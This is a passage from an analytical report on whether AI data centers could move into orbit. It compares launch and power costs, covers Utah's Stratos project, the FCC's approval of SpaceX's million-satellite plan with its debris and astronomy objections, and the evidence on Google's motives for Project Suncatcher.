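The county also tightened its rules, adopting a 180-day moratorium on new data centers in June. On 2 December the commissioners replaced it with a permanent ban on large data centers in the county's unincorporated areas. The ban covers those that need at least 10 MW of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. The commissioners also zoned the unzoned land so that future developers would have to go through the planning commission. Stratos is exempt, even though its first phase would need 150 times the new power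 limit, so the residents' campaign has done more to block future large data centers in the county than to stop Stratos.

In October the developers applied again for rights to water from the same area. By the 1 December deadline, the state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, had received more than 900 formal protests signed by thousands of people, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). Five environmental groups also challenged the application. Wilhelmsen has yet to decide. A refusal would be a serious problem, since the gas plant needs water and the developers have promised not to take it from the lake.

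Palandjian insists that Stratos "is not on hold". In October he said the project was in pre-development. He said engineers were still designing the gas supply and power plant, and that engineering, environmental and economic studies were under way. He gave no timeline. His account is consistent with MIDA's pause, because a company can keep designing while the agency waits for the courts.

The project also seems to lack a tenant, as none had been publicly named by late July. O'Leary said in June that the need for batteries, solar or wind power would depend on "the tenant, the hyperscaler", meaning a company that runs very large data centers. He discussed how to pay for the project in an interview with Carlisle (2026), *In new interview, O’Leary talks that poll and paying for Box Elder*. Financing a data center this large without a tenant would be difficult even if every resident supported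 it, so opposition may not be the only thing slowing Stratos down.

### On-site power and Google

Stratos offers little evidence about whether a shortage of grid power is pushing companies toward orbit. The governor's office said that the project would produce all of its electricity on site and put no pressure on the grid. Power independent of the grid was part of MIDA's purpose from the start because the military wanted it. A project this large also needed its own power for practical reasons, since few utilities could quickly connect a customer that might use twice as much electricity as the whole state.

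However, the power plant made local consent harder to get. It was the main reason for the first water application, and it added heat and air pollution that residents would not have faced from a data center on the grid.

The reporting on Stratos does not connect it to Google, and Stratos became public more than a year after Google began testing its chips for space. There is no evidence that Google's managers changed the satellite project because of the dispute, though they could have followed it and worried about their own sites. Stratos was also unusual in having a celebrity developer, an enormous site and a state agency that bypassed the county's planners. A company that wants to avoid O'Leary's problems could propose a smaller project and talk to residents before the vote, which is much cheaper than launching satellites.

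## Whether solar power in orbit can replace power on Earth

O'Leary plans to avoid the grid by building a gas plant next to his computers, while Google's design would attach the computers to solar panels in orbit. Engineers have proposed collecting solar power in space for decades, but they have struggled to find a good way to send it to the ground. Google would use the power in orbit and send down only data.

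### How much more energy a panel gets in orbit

Above the atmosphere, a panel facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kW of sunlight per square meter. In a dawn–dusk orbit it does so almost around the clock, for a total of nearly 12,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per square meter a year. A panel on the ground receives less because of night, weather, the air itself, and the low angle of the Sun in the morning and evening. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's preprint on the project, estimates that a panel in orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at mid-latitude, which implies about 1,500 kWh per square meter a year for the panel on the ground.

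Orbit has a smaller advantage over sunnier places on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that a solar panel in orbit produces three to five times as much electricity as one at a good site on the ground. This is the fairer comparison because a company can choose where to put its panels, and it could match one panel in orbit by installing three to five in a desert.

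Those desert panels would still produce nothing at night, so a data center that relied on them would need a lot of batteries or a backup gas plant. Solar power in orbit is steady and needs little storage. To an AI company, that steadiness is probably worth more than the extra energy, since solar panels are cheap but chips are too expensive to leave idle every night.

Computing in orbit would also avoid the two grid problems that matter most in PJM's territory. A satellite needs no utility connection, so its owner skips a queue that Forethought says can last up to five years in many US regions. It also draws no grid power on the hottest afternoon of the year, so PJM doesn't have to buy capacity for it. But a data center on Earth with an on-site power plant can avoid both problems too.

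How much computing could move to orbit depends partly on the data links between satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want each link to carry about 10 terabits per second, at least a hundred times what commercial satellite links carry now. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so they would fly neighboring satellites only 100 to 200 meters apart, where the receiver catches much more of the light. In a bench test, they have reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction.

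Until links like these work in space, Forethought expects orbit to be useful mainly for inference, because a single satellite can answer a question on its own. But Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin plans its own computing satellites, said in October 2025 that giant training clusters "will be better built in space", according to The Space Review. Forethought's view fits the current technology better, and if it is right, training will still need electricity from the ground for some time.

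### What "free energy" costs to launch

The sunlight in NPR's phrase "virtually unlimited free energy" is just as free in Arizona. In orbit, though, the owner also pays to launch the equipment that captures it, by the kilogram. Spreading the launch payment over the satellite's working life gives a yearly cost to set against an electricity bill:

*yearly launch cost per kW = launch price per kg × satellite mass per kW ÷ lifetime in years*

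Suppose a satellite weighs 20 kg for each kilowatt it generates and lasts five years. Launching it costs $14,400 per kW a year at $3,600 per kg, or $800 at $200 per kg. A data center that buys power at 8 cents per kWh and runs all 8,760 hours of the year pays about $700 per kW a year. With these inputs, the two costs are equal at a launch price of about $175 per kg.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the higher price for SpaceX's Falcon 9, the rocket that carried Google's prototype. Other estimates of today's launch costs are lower. Forethought uses about $1,500 per kg, and the investment firm ARK estimates SpaceX's own costs at about $1,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. Even at $1,000, the formula gives $4,000 per kW a year, almost six times the electricity bill.

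Google's preprint includes the same calculation for four kinds of satellite already in orbit. The mass per kilowatt below is each satellite's mass divided by its power, using the preprint's figures.

| Satellite | Mass per kW | Lifetime | Yearly cost per kW at $3,600/kg | Yearly cost per kW at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 kg | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
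| Iridium | 430 kg | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |

Google's case depends on the Starlink v2 mini, in the first row. SpaceX has not published how much power it generates, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated 28 kW from the apparent size of its panels. All four are communications satellites, whose designers had little reason to minimize weight per kilowatt, so the heavier ones are a poor guide to what a computing satellite would weigh. But the Starlink is an imperfect guide too, because it doesn't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them.

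According to the preprint, US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kW a year on power, including power for cooling and other overhead, assuming electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kWh. At $200 per kg, launching a Starlink-like satellite would cost less than power at the expensive end of that range but more than power at the cheap end. Companies that build very large data centers usually look for cheap power, so computing in orbit probably has to beat the lower figures.

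The comparison also favors orbit because an electricity price already covers the cost of building the power plant, whereas the launch cost covers only delivery of the panels, not the panels themselves. The formula also omits the costs of the rest of the satellite, the chips, the ground stations and any failures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt a full economic study. They left out chips because a company needs them in either place, which is reasonable only if the chips do as much computing in orbit as on the ground.

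Cooling alone could change the result. Forethought estimates that lightweight radiators would make up 2% to 5% of the total cost of an orbital data center, less than cooling costs on Earth, but nobody has yet flown such radiators at the required size. Forethought's pessimistic case assumes no improvement on the International Space Station's 1990s radiators. In that case, cooling would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $100 per kg. That equals an extra 35 kg per kilowatt, which would nearly triple the 20 kg in the worked example.

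Technicians replace failed chips on Earth but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served a failed chip go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based largely on failures in a Meta cluster on the ground, so only 62% would still work after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of the launch and of all the hardware except the chips. This adjustment is probably cautious, since about 80% of the chips would be working on average over the five years. But there is very little data on how often AI chips fail in orbit, and radiation could make the rate much higher.

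Electricity in orbit would be cheap but not free, even if launches became about 30 times cheaper than Forethought's estimate of today's cost. At that launch cost, $50 per kg, Forethought calculates that the electricity would cost between 2.5 and 4.5 cents per kWh, including the panels.

### How much cheap power would save

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. At 8 cents per kWh, electricity for a 1 GW data center costs about $3.5 billion over five years. Forethought puts the total cost over the same period at $37.6 billion, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. Electricity is therefore about 9% of the total, and hardware is 68%. The backers of the Westfield project gave a much larger share for electricity, but it was a share of operating costs alone.

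Free electricity would save the owner less than a tenth of the total cost. That saving would disappear if the chips did 14% less work over their lives than the same chips on the ground, which a delay could easily cause. If building, launching and checking a satellite took eight months longer than installing the chips in a building, the owner would lose about as much on unused hardware as it saved on power.

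An orbital data center would also save money on other things, such as the building and most of the staff. Forethought's study compares full costs for 1 GW of computing over five years. It spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, but the cost of satellites over only five, because a satellite's panels come down with its chips.

| Where | Main assumptions | Cost over five years | Compared with the grid |
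|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | On the grid | $37.6 billion | – |
| Earth | Off the grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | 2% less |
| Earth | Off the grid, full battery backup | $42.5 billion | 13% more |
| Orbit | Launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | 28% more |
| Orbit | Launch at $100/kg, hardware 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | 7% less |
| Orbit | Launch at $50/kg, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | 19% less |

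Power in orbit becomes slightly cheaper than grid power at a launch price of around $100 per kg, half the target in Google's preprint. The 7% saving is well within the uncertainty of an estimate for hardware that nobody has built. The most favorable case saves a more meaningful 19%, but only with very cheap launches and equipment less than half as heavy as that used on Earth.

Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales writes about the satellite industry and used to work for Viasat, which formally opposed SpaceX's plan for a million computing satellites. ABI Research's *SpaceX Just Solved Starmind and the Space Industry’s Biggest Bottleneck* describes a more optimistic model, in which the cost per watt in orbit approaches that on the ground if launch and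 manufacturing costs fall.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because they depend heavily on the launch price. Forethought's launch scenarios imply a weight of about 41 kg per kilowatt, twice that of the worked example. At that weight and today's price of $1,500 per kg, launching 1 GW would cost about $62 billion, far more than the whole data center would cost on Earth. Someone who doubts that launches will become 15 times cheaper should expect orbit to stay much more expensive.

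### What it costs to wait for power

The best argument for paying more for power is that chips earn nothing without it. At Forethought's prices, the hardware for a 1 GW data center costs about $5.1 billion a year over its five-year life, or $14 million a day, while the electricity costs less than $2 million a day. A company with idle chips could pay double for power for all five years and still come out ahead if that let it switch them on nine months sooner.

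Few companies would buy that many chips before they had somewhere to power them, so the loss would mostly be missed revenue. That is still a real loss for Google, since Pichai has said that demand for its AI services exceeds supply.

The cost of waiting for a grid connection explains why so many developers plan their own gas plants, but it is a much weaker argument for orbit. Forethought estimates that solar panels with gas backup cost no more than the grid and avoid the queue. Elon Musk's company xAI brought its Memphis data center online in 122 days by generating its own power on site. Even solar panels with full battery backup cost $4.9 billion more than the grid, slightly less than leaving the chips idle for a year, so a company facing a longer wait is better off building its own power supply on the ground. Paying $62 billion for launches would make sense only if the alternative were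 to leave the chips idle for about 12 years.

On-site power also has limits. Gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years, and a large gas plant gives residents more to object to, as happened with Stratos. Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine backlog but need a lot of land. If all of these options became much harder to use, it could be worth paying substantially more to put data centers in orbit. Forethought does not consider any of the limits on building data centers on Earth currently binding.

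### How many launches a gigawatt takes

At 20 kg per kilowatt, satellites with 1 GW of computing would weigh 20,000 tonnes. ABI Research estimates that Falcon 9 rockets carry about 2,400 tons a year over roughly 165 launches. If they carried nothing else, those launches could put about 120 MW of computing in orbit, equal to six of the medium-sized data centers that Fortune described.

Plans for larger amounts depend on Starship, the rocket that SpaceX is developing and hopes to reuse completely. A gigawatt takes 200 launches if each Starship carries 100 tonnes, or 100 launches if each carries the 200 tonnes that SpaceX intends for a later version. Because the satellites last about five years, the owner has to replace about a fifth of them every year to keep the same capacity.

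SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year, according to Canales, but by the start of December 2026 Starship had reached orbit only twice. If SpaceX used all 145 launches for computing satellites, at 100 tonnes each, it could add about 0.7 GW a year. The total would level off at 3.6 GW, because old satellites would then be failing as fast as new ones arrived. The Berkeley forecast implies that the average power use of US data centers will grow by almost 9 GW a year between 2024 and 2030. Putting that growth alone in orbit would take more than 1,700 launches a year.

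A similar number has appeared in the press with a different meaning. TechCrunch reported on 1 October 2026, in an article Maxwell cites, that Google thinks Starship has to launch 1,600 times before data centers in space become viable. This is probably an updated version of a figure in Google's preprint, about 1,800 launches, which is the total SpaceX would have to make for all its customers before the price falls to $200 per kg. It is easy to misread as the number of rockets needed to carry a data center.

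Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based that figure on SpaceX's past prices, which fell by about 20% each time the total mass the company had launched doubled. They start from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total and charged about $1,800 per kg. The price has to fall to a ninth of that, or about $200 per kg, which takes almost ten doublings and raises the total launched to about 370,000 tonnes. At 200 tonnes per Starship, that would take about 1,800 launches, or 180 a year for ten years.

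The result is very sensitive to the 20% rate. The preprint reports that different readings of SpaceX's history give rates from 18% to 24%. From the same starting point, a 24% rate would require only about 500 launches, and an 18% rate about 4,300. Prices also already seem to be higher than the curve predicts. One year of Falcon 9 launches at the recent pace would raise the total from 400 tonnes to 2,800, which should bring the price down to about $960 per kg, but Forethought estimates today's price at $1,500.

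One reason may be that SpaceX has little competition and can keep its prices well above its costs, which matters for Google because it has to buy its launches. The preprint also estimates Starship's costs directly and finds that they could fall to $60 per kg or less if SpaceX flies each part ten times. At a profit margin of 75%, the highest estimate it cites for SpaceX, customers would pay up to about $240 per kg. Forethought calculates costs of $93 per kg for the same reuse, which would mean a price of about $370 at that margin. SpaceX plans computing satellites of its own, and could therefore find orbit worthwhile years before Google does.

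SpaceX's ambitions are far larger than any of these figures. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that SpaceX's proposed million satellites would generate 120 GW, more than the 74 GW that all US data centers would draw on average in 2030 under the Berkeley forecast. For now, the number of rockets is a much tighter limit than the amount of sunlight. SpaceX wants to add 100 GW a year and has acknowledged in a financial filing that this "will require thousands of launches per year". At 20 kg per kilowatt, it would take 10,000 launches a year, even with 200 tonnes on each rocket. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues believe the dawn–dusk orbits have room for terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of computing.

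### When orbit might become competitive

Forecasts range from two years to two decades. Musk gave the earliest in January 2026, saying that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two years, "three at the latest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Pichai told Fox News in late 2025 that Google was "a decade or so away" from seeing orbit as a more normal way to build data centers (Quartz, 2026). Beals told NPR in October 2026 that he expected it to take more than five years for orbit to become cheaper. The table also includes Bezos's forecast, from The Space Review.

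| Who | When | Forecast | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | Space is the cheapest place for AI | 2028–2029 |
| Forethought | May 2026 | Orbit can compete on cost if Starship stays on track | 2029–2031 |
| Beals | October 2026 | Orbit is not cheaper within five years | after 2031 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | November 2025 | Launches cost $200 per kg or less | about 2035 |
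| Pichai | Late 2025 | Orbit is a "more normal way to build data centers" | about 2035 |
| Bezos | October 2025 | Orbit beats the cost of data centers on Earth | by about 2045 |

Beals's estimate deserves more weight than Musk's. Beals expects a long wait even though he runs the project and has every reason to be hopeful, while Musk's company sells the launches. The preprint's date also applies only to the launch price. By Forethought's figures, orbit would still be somewhat more expensive than the grid at $200 per kg, so Google could get the price it hopes for in 2035 and still need a lower one.

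Orbital computing could also compete on cost and still be small compared with computing on Earth. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX makes 1,095 launches in 2031 and puts about 4 GW of computing in orbit, a small fraction of what companies will have built on Earth by then. In the fast scenario, up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. That would require Starship to become rapidly reusable by 2027 and fly more than 10,000 times in 2028, which looks very unlikely because it has reached orbit only twice.

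Grid shortages are due much sooner. PJM's capacity falls short of its target from June 2027. A data center that joined Dominion's queue in 2024 and waited the full seven years would get power in 2031, when Beals's five years end. A transmission line that takes four to eight years would be ready between 2030 and 2034 if work started now. On Google's dates, computing in orbit would become affordable at about the time the slower solutions on the ground are finished.

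Solar power in orbit could still help with a later shortage. NERC forecasts rising peak demand through about 2035, and utilities may not build fast enough to keep up. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that Google should start the early steps now because such a project takes so long to reach a useful size. That is a sensible reason to pay for a few test satellites, although a company that needs another gigawatt in 2028 will have to get it on Earth.

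## Who must approve computing in orbit, and who objects

Astronomers, environmental groups, rival satellite companies and members of the public had already spent months opposing SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites when NPR described orbit as a place with "no protesters" in October 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved the plan anyway on 25 November. Opponents of computing in orbit have much less power than a town council.

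### Which agencies decide

No single agency decides whether a company may put computers in orbit. An American operator needs the approvals below.

| Approval | Who decides | How outsiders can object |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequencies and a plan to limit debris | FCC | Comments, or a petition to deny the application |
| Launch license, and a reentry license for vehicles that return | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Comments on the environmental review |
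| Use of a launch site | FAA, with NASA or the Space Force at federal sites | Comments on the environmental review |

The FCC's authority over satellites comes from their use of radio. SpaceX plans to send nearly all its data by laser and use radio only as a backup, but that backup link is enough to require FCC approval for the whole constellation. NASA can comment on an application but cannot veto it.

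The rocket company obtains the launch license, so Google can leave that to SpaceX or another provider. Google or its partner Planet would still need FCC approval for Google's 81-satellite cluster. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, lists nine companies planning data centers in orbit. Five are American, and so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application.

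### SpaceX's million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC to approve a constellation of one million satellites, which it calls Starmind. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), so Starmind could have about 59 times as many. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice dated 4 February, gave the public 30 days to respond.

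Anyone could file a response to SpaceX's application to the FCC. The American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's satellite business all asked the FCC to deny it, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). So did Bill Stewart, a New York resident who also started an online petition. SpaceX had asked to skip some of the FCC's competition rules, and in *Major Legal Breakthrough & The "Smoking Gun" in Our Fight*, Stewart (2026) cited the startup Starcloud to dispute SpaceX's claim that its system was the first of its kind.

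The table compares SpaceX's request with the FCC's decision, using Smith's account and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

| Subject | SpaceX's request | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | 500 to 1,002 km |
| Radio from space to the ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies |
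| Deadlines | Exemption | 1 satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038, all by 2040 |
| Disposal without burning up in the atmosphere | Permission for some satellites | Deferred |

Opponents may not deserve much credit for the narrower limits. SpaceX had already offered to use only part of the radio band in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, and its sample layout there reached no higher than 1,002 km. The deadlines do restrict the company, though the first requires only one satellite within seven years.

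The FCC has sometimes been more cautious. In January it let SpaceX expand its second-generation Starlink internet network to 15,000 satellites but put off a decision on the rest. The FCC could have approved Starmind in stages too.

### Collisions and debris

A collision at orbital speed can break two satellites into thousands of fragments, each able to destroy another satellite, in a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that Starmind could cause one. He also called the million satellites "a fantasy" that would never happen, and if he is right about that, the risk is much smaller.

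SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this figure by adding up the volumes of imaginary tubes, each one kilometer wide, around the planned orbits. This is a poor measure of collision risk, which depends on how often objects cross paths and how many of them can't steer.

The tubes would be crowded. SpaceX's sample layout puts 11,131 satellites in a single ring in some of the sun-synchronous orbits, at an altitude of about 725 km. Such a ring is about 44,600 km around, so the satellites would be about 4 km, or half a second, apart. Because they all move in the same direction at the same speed, this is safe enough while they work. The danger comes from failed satellites and from debris crossing the ring.

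SpaceX has a strong safety record. It operates more than 10,000 satellites and reported in March that only one inactive satellite remained in orbit. But most Starlink satellites fly low enough that drag from the thin air brings a dead one down within a few years. At 700 to 1,000 km, a dead satellite can stay up for decades or centuries. If 1% of a million satellites failed before SpaceX could dispose of them, 10,000 would be uncontrolled, more than half the number of satellites in orbit when SpaceX applied.

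The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation without a final debris plan for satellites that will operate above 600 km, where failures would do the most lasting harm. SpaceX must provide that plan before deploying any of those satellites, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). The FCC also wants more detail on SpaceX's idea of sending retired satellites into orbit around the Sun.

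SpaceX dismissed much of the criticism as an attempt by competitors to slow it down. Amazon, for example, had warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' rockets. Amazon has a commercial interest, but NASA, which works closely with SpaceX, also raised concerns about collisions, satellite disposal and launch windows. SpaceX promised to share its orbits and schedules with NASA and said that its existing satellites had not significantly restricted launches.

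Google has said much less about debris. SatNews' *Google Addresses Orbital Debris Risks for Project Suncatcher AI Constellation* (2026) reports that Google is aiming for a sun-synchronous orbit at about 650 km, in one of the most congested regions near Earth, and that its satellites will need advanced autonomous controls to hold formation while avoiding debris. The satellites would fly only 100 to 200 meters apart, so one that swerves to avoid a fragment could endanger the next. Starmind would make avoiding collisions harder, because many of SpaceX's satellites would have to pass through Google's altitude on their way up and at the end of their lives. Google could come to share some of the astronomers' and Amazon's complaints about crowding.

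### Brighter skies

The constant sunlight that powers a computing satellite also makes it visible from the ground. The American Astronomical Society expects Starmind's satellites to be larger and brighter than existing ones and to stay visible for longer each night. TechSpot reported that the first model SpaceX has shown is almost 230 feet across, wider than a Boeing 747-8.

SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, a threshold that several astronomical organizations recommend. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and most people can't see anything beyond about magnitude 6 even under a dark sky. Meeting the target would largely answer objections about the view from a backyard and about wildlife disturbed by brighter nights. Large telescopes would still record the satellites as streaks, and a million satellites would leave many of them. The target is voluntary, since the FCC has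 no brightness rules and SpaceX argues that the agency has no power to make any.

Heat may be a harder problem than reflected light, because infrared telescopes can detect the heat a computing satellite gives off. SpaceX can turn a solar panel or shade a surface to reduce reflections, but a satellite must give off heat to avoid overheating. The company acknowledges that there is no widely accepted standard for these emissions, and it is working with the National Science Foundation on models and guidelines.

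Astronomers also worried that the combined radio signals from so many satellites would interfere with radio telescopes. This objection is weaker for Starmind than for an internet constellation, because the FCC allows Starmind to use radio only for backup and emergencies.

A week after the approval, Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* that astronomers were still warning of damage to research. Google's 81 satellites would add little to this risk. But Google would need about 8,300 satellites like SpaceX's, which supply 120 kW each, to match one 1 GW data center.

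### Soot, metals and the missing review

Rockets release soot and other exhaust high in the atmosphere, and satellites that burn up on reentry leave particles of aluminum oxide. If Starmind's satellites last about five years, SpaceX would have to retire 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day.

In its March filing, SpaceX cited two European Space Agency studies which found that satellites burning up had a negligible effect compared with other human activities. It also cited a 2022 US Government Accountability Office estimate that rocket launches "presently" reduced total stratospheric ozone by much less than 0.1%. These findings are reasonable grounds for thinking that today's launches do little damage, but they are much weaker evidence about a future with thousands of launches and 200,000 reentries a year. SpaceX itself acknowledges gaps in the science of how satellites burn up.

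SpaceX also replies that reusable rockets pollute less than disposable ones, and that it will start with far fewer satellites, measure the effects and adjust. Starting small is sensible, but the deadlines leave limited time to learn from the results. After launching the first 100,000 satellites by late 2035, SpaceX would have to launch another 400,000 in three years to meet them.

The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act, which can take months (Neenan, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from this requirement (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). Eight weeks later, it approved Starmind and declined to consider effects on the environment or astronomy,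 which it said were outside its jurisdiction.

The environmental law group Earthjustice says the FCC broke the law. Tim Whitehouse, director of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, called the approval "reckless" in Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX’s 1 Million Data Center* (2026). SpaceX's main legal argument is that the act excludes decisions whose effects fall "entirely outside" US jurisdiction. But some of Starmind's effects would reach the United States, because people there could see the satellites, and the particles could drift through the air overhead.

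The courts have sided with the FCC before. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Viasat could not sue over the environmental effects of satellite collisions because the threat was too speculative. In 2024 the same court upheld the FCC's decision to approve 7,500 Starlink satellites without an environmental assessment. Opponents would have a better case against a constellation more than 100 times as large, although the FCC's new exemption is another obstacle for them.

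### Neighbors of the launch pads

People who live near launch sites complain about noise, the objection most like that of a data center's neighbors. A fully reusable Starship makes noise when it takes off and again when each of its two stages returns, usually with a sonic boom. The FAA has approved Starship launches from pad 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*.

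A few launches a month might bother people no more than an airport does, and some residents work in the space industry. But SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of computing a year, which would require about 14 launches a day across all of its pads if each rocket carried 200 tonnes and the satellites weighed about 10 kg per kilowatt, as the company expects. That is half the weight assumed in the earlier estimate of 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX would need many more pads or a much busier schedule than the FAA has approved, and each new site would give more people a reason to object.

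SpaceX says the FAA already reviews the environmental effects of launches, so the FCC shouldn't repeat the work. The appeals court accepted that reasoning in 2024. But the FAA typically examines a set number of launches at one site, not whether a million satellites are worth all the launches they require.

### What orbit changes about consent

A county can often block a data center by refusing to rezone the land. A satellite application is easier to comment on but much harder to stop. The Royal Astronomical Society in Britain and the European Southern Observatory both filed objections to Starmind, but no objector, American or foreign, could force a public vote on it. The FCC acknowledged a "substantial number" of public comments and dismissed those on subjects it considers outside its authority.

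The astronomical society asked the FCC to protect optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can take it into account. Some harms in orbit have no official clearly responsible for them, whereas a developer on Earth may face too many officials who can refuse a project.

The harms of computing in orbit are also spread across more people. Data center noise gives a few households a strong reason to object at council meetings, whereas a slightly brighter sky or thinner ozone layer affects billions of people, few of whom will ever write to the FCC. Weak opposition therefore doesn't show that the total harm is small. Supporters can reasonably answer that a national agency should be able to approve something useful to millions of people without giving every town a veto. That argument would be stronger if the agency had considered the environmental harm before deciding.

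Moving a data center to orbit would spare a town the building, its noise and its demand for cooling water. The computing would no longer raise local electricity bills or require a gas plant nearby. SpaceX is right to claim these benefits, although factories would still use land, water and power to build the satellites. But the town would lose the construction jobs and property taxes that can persuade residents to accept a data center. Distrust of AI would remain, and people far from any data center would have new reasons to object to the satellites.

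Google would probably find the FCC easier to satisfy than a hostile council. The agency took less than ten months to approve a million satellites, and its decision to set aside concerns about astronomy and the environment should help later applicants. But depending on one agency is also risky. After failing in Indianapolis, Google could look for land elsewhere. If a serious collision led the FCC to stop approving computing satellites, Google could seek a license abroad, as some operators do, but would still need the FCC's permission to exchange radio signals with ground stations in the United States.

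## Whether power and opposition explain Google's decision

An easier regulator would be an advantage of computing in orbit, but that doesn't show Google chose orbit for that reason. Google hasn't published the internal discussions that led to Suncatcher, so the evidence about its motives is mostly indirect. The table lists the evidence we would expect to find if electricity supply or local opposition affected whether, when or how fast Google pursued the project.

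| Evidence | If electricity shortages were a cause | If local opposition was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Google's managers would say that grids can't supply enough power for AI | They would mention permits or residents, unless they wanted to avoid offending towns |
| Timing | Shortages would come before the project began or sped up | Serious disputes would come before the project began or sped up |
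| Spending | Google would spend enough on orbit to replace power it couldn't get on Earth | Google would move money from contested sites to satellites |
| Other explanations | Research ambitions and competition would leave much of the decision unexplained | Research ambitions and competition would leave much of the decision unexplained |

### What Google gives as its reasons

Google's public explanation for the project starts with solar energy. *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), published by Google, presents the project as a way to "harness the full power of the Sun". In a longer post the same day, Beals wrote that "space may be the best place to scale AI compute". Rogelberg reported that Pichai said he wanted to "better harness the energy from the sun". Almost a year later, Beals told NPR that Google was looking for "the best way to use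 solar power" for AI.

The next table shows which of four possible reasons each statement includes. For the two interviews, it covers only the remarks that reporters quoted.

| Statement | Solar energy | Land, water or other resources | Grid limits | Local opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's short announcement, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Beals's post, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
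| Google's preprint, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, but it discusses rising energy demand | No |
| Pichai's interview, late 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Beals's interview, October 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

The preprint has the fullest explanation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that Google cut the energy used by a typical Gemini query by a factor of 33 in one year, but that use of AI grew even faster, causing a "rapid increase in data center energy demand". They expect that demand to keep growing and conclude that "at some point in the future" the best way to power AI will probably be to use the Sun more directly. They mention the effect on land and water only as an "additional benefit". Their argument is about how much energy AI will eventually need, and would be much the same if Google could connect its next data center to the grid without delay.

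The near-constant sunlight in a dawn–dusk orbit is a better reason to put computing in space than the Sun's total output. Both the preprint and Beals's post cite that output, which is more than 100 trillion times humanity's total electricity production, but nearly all of it misses Earth and would also miss Google's satellites. The sunlight that does reach Earth is still tens of thousands of times that production, so the Sun's total output doesn't explain why anyone should leave the ground.

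By September 2026, Google was writing more about how to put chips in orbit than about its reasons for doing so. The summary of Beals's post on the coming launch mentions hardware survival and cooling, which Beals calls "a crucial research challenge".

Neither Beals nor Pichai gives local opposition as a reason in any of these statements. That is fairly weak evidence that opposition played no part, because Google was still asking towns like Hermantown for permission to build and had little to gain by saying it wanted to get away from them. It had less reason to keep quiet about the grid. Other companies openly cite limits on power as their reason for going to orbit. Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud, calls this "the main reason" in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*. He says a new 100 MW energy project can take five to ten years to permit, particularly in North America.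 Johnston sells computing in orbit and benefits from making it look difficult to build on the ground, but unlike Google, he explains the move by a present shortage.

### What had happened by February 2025

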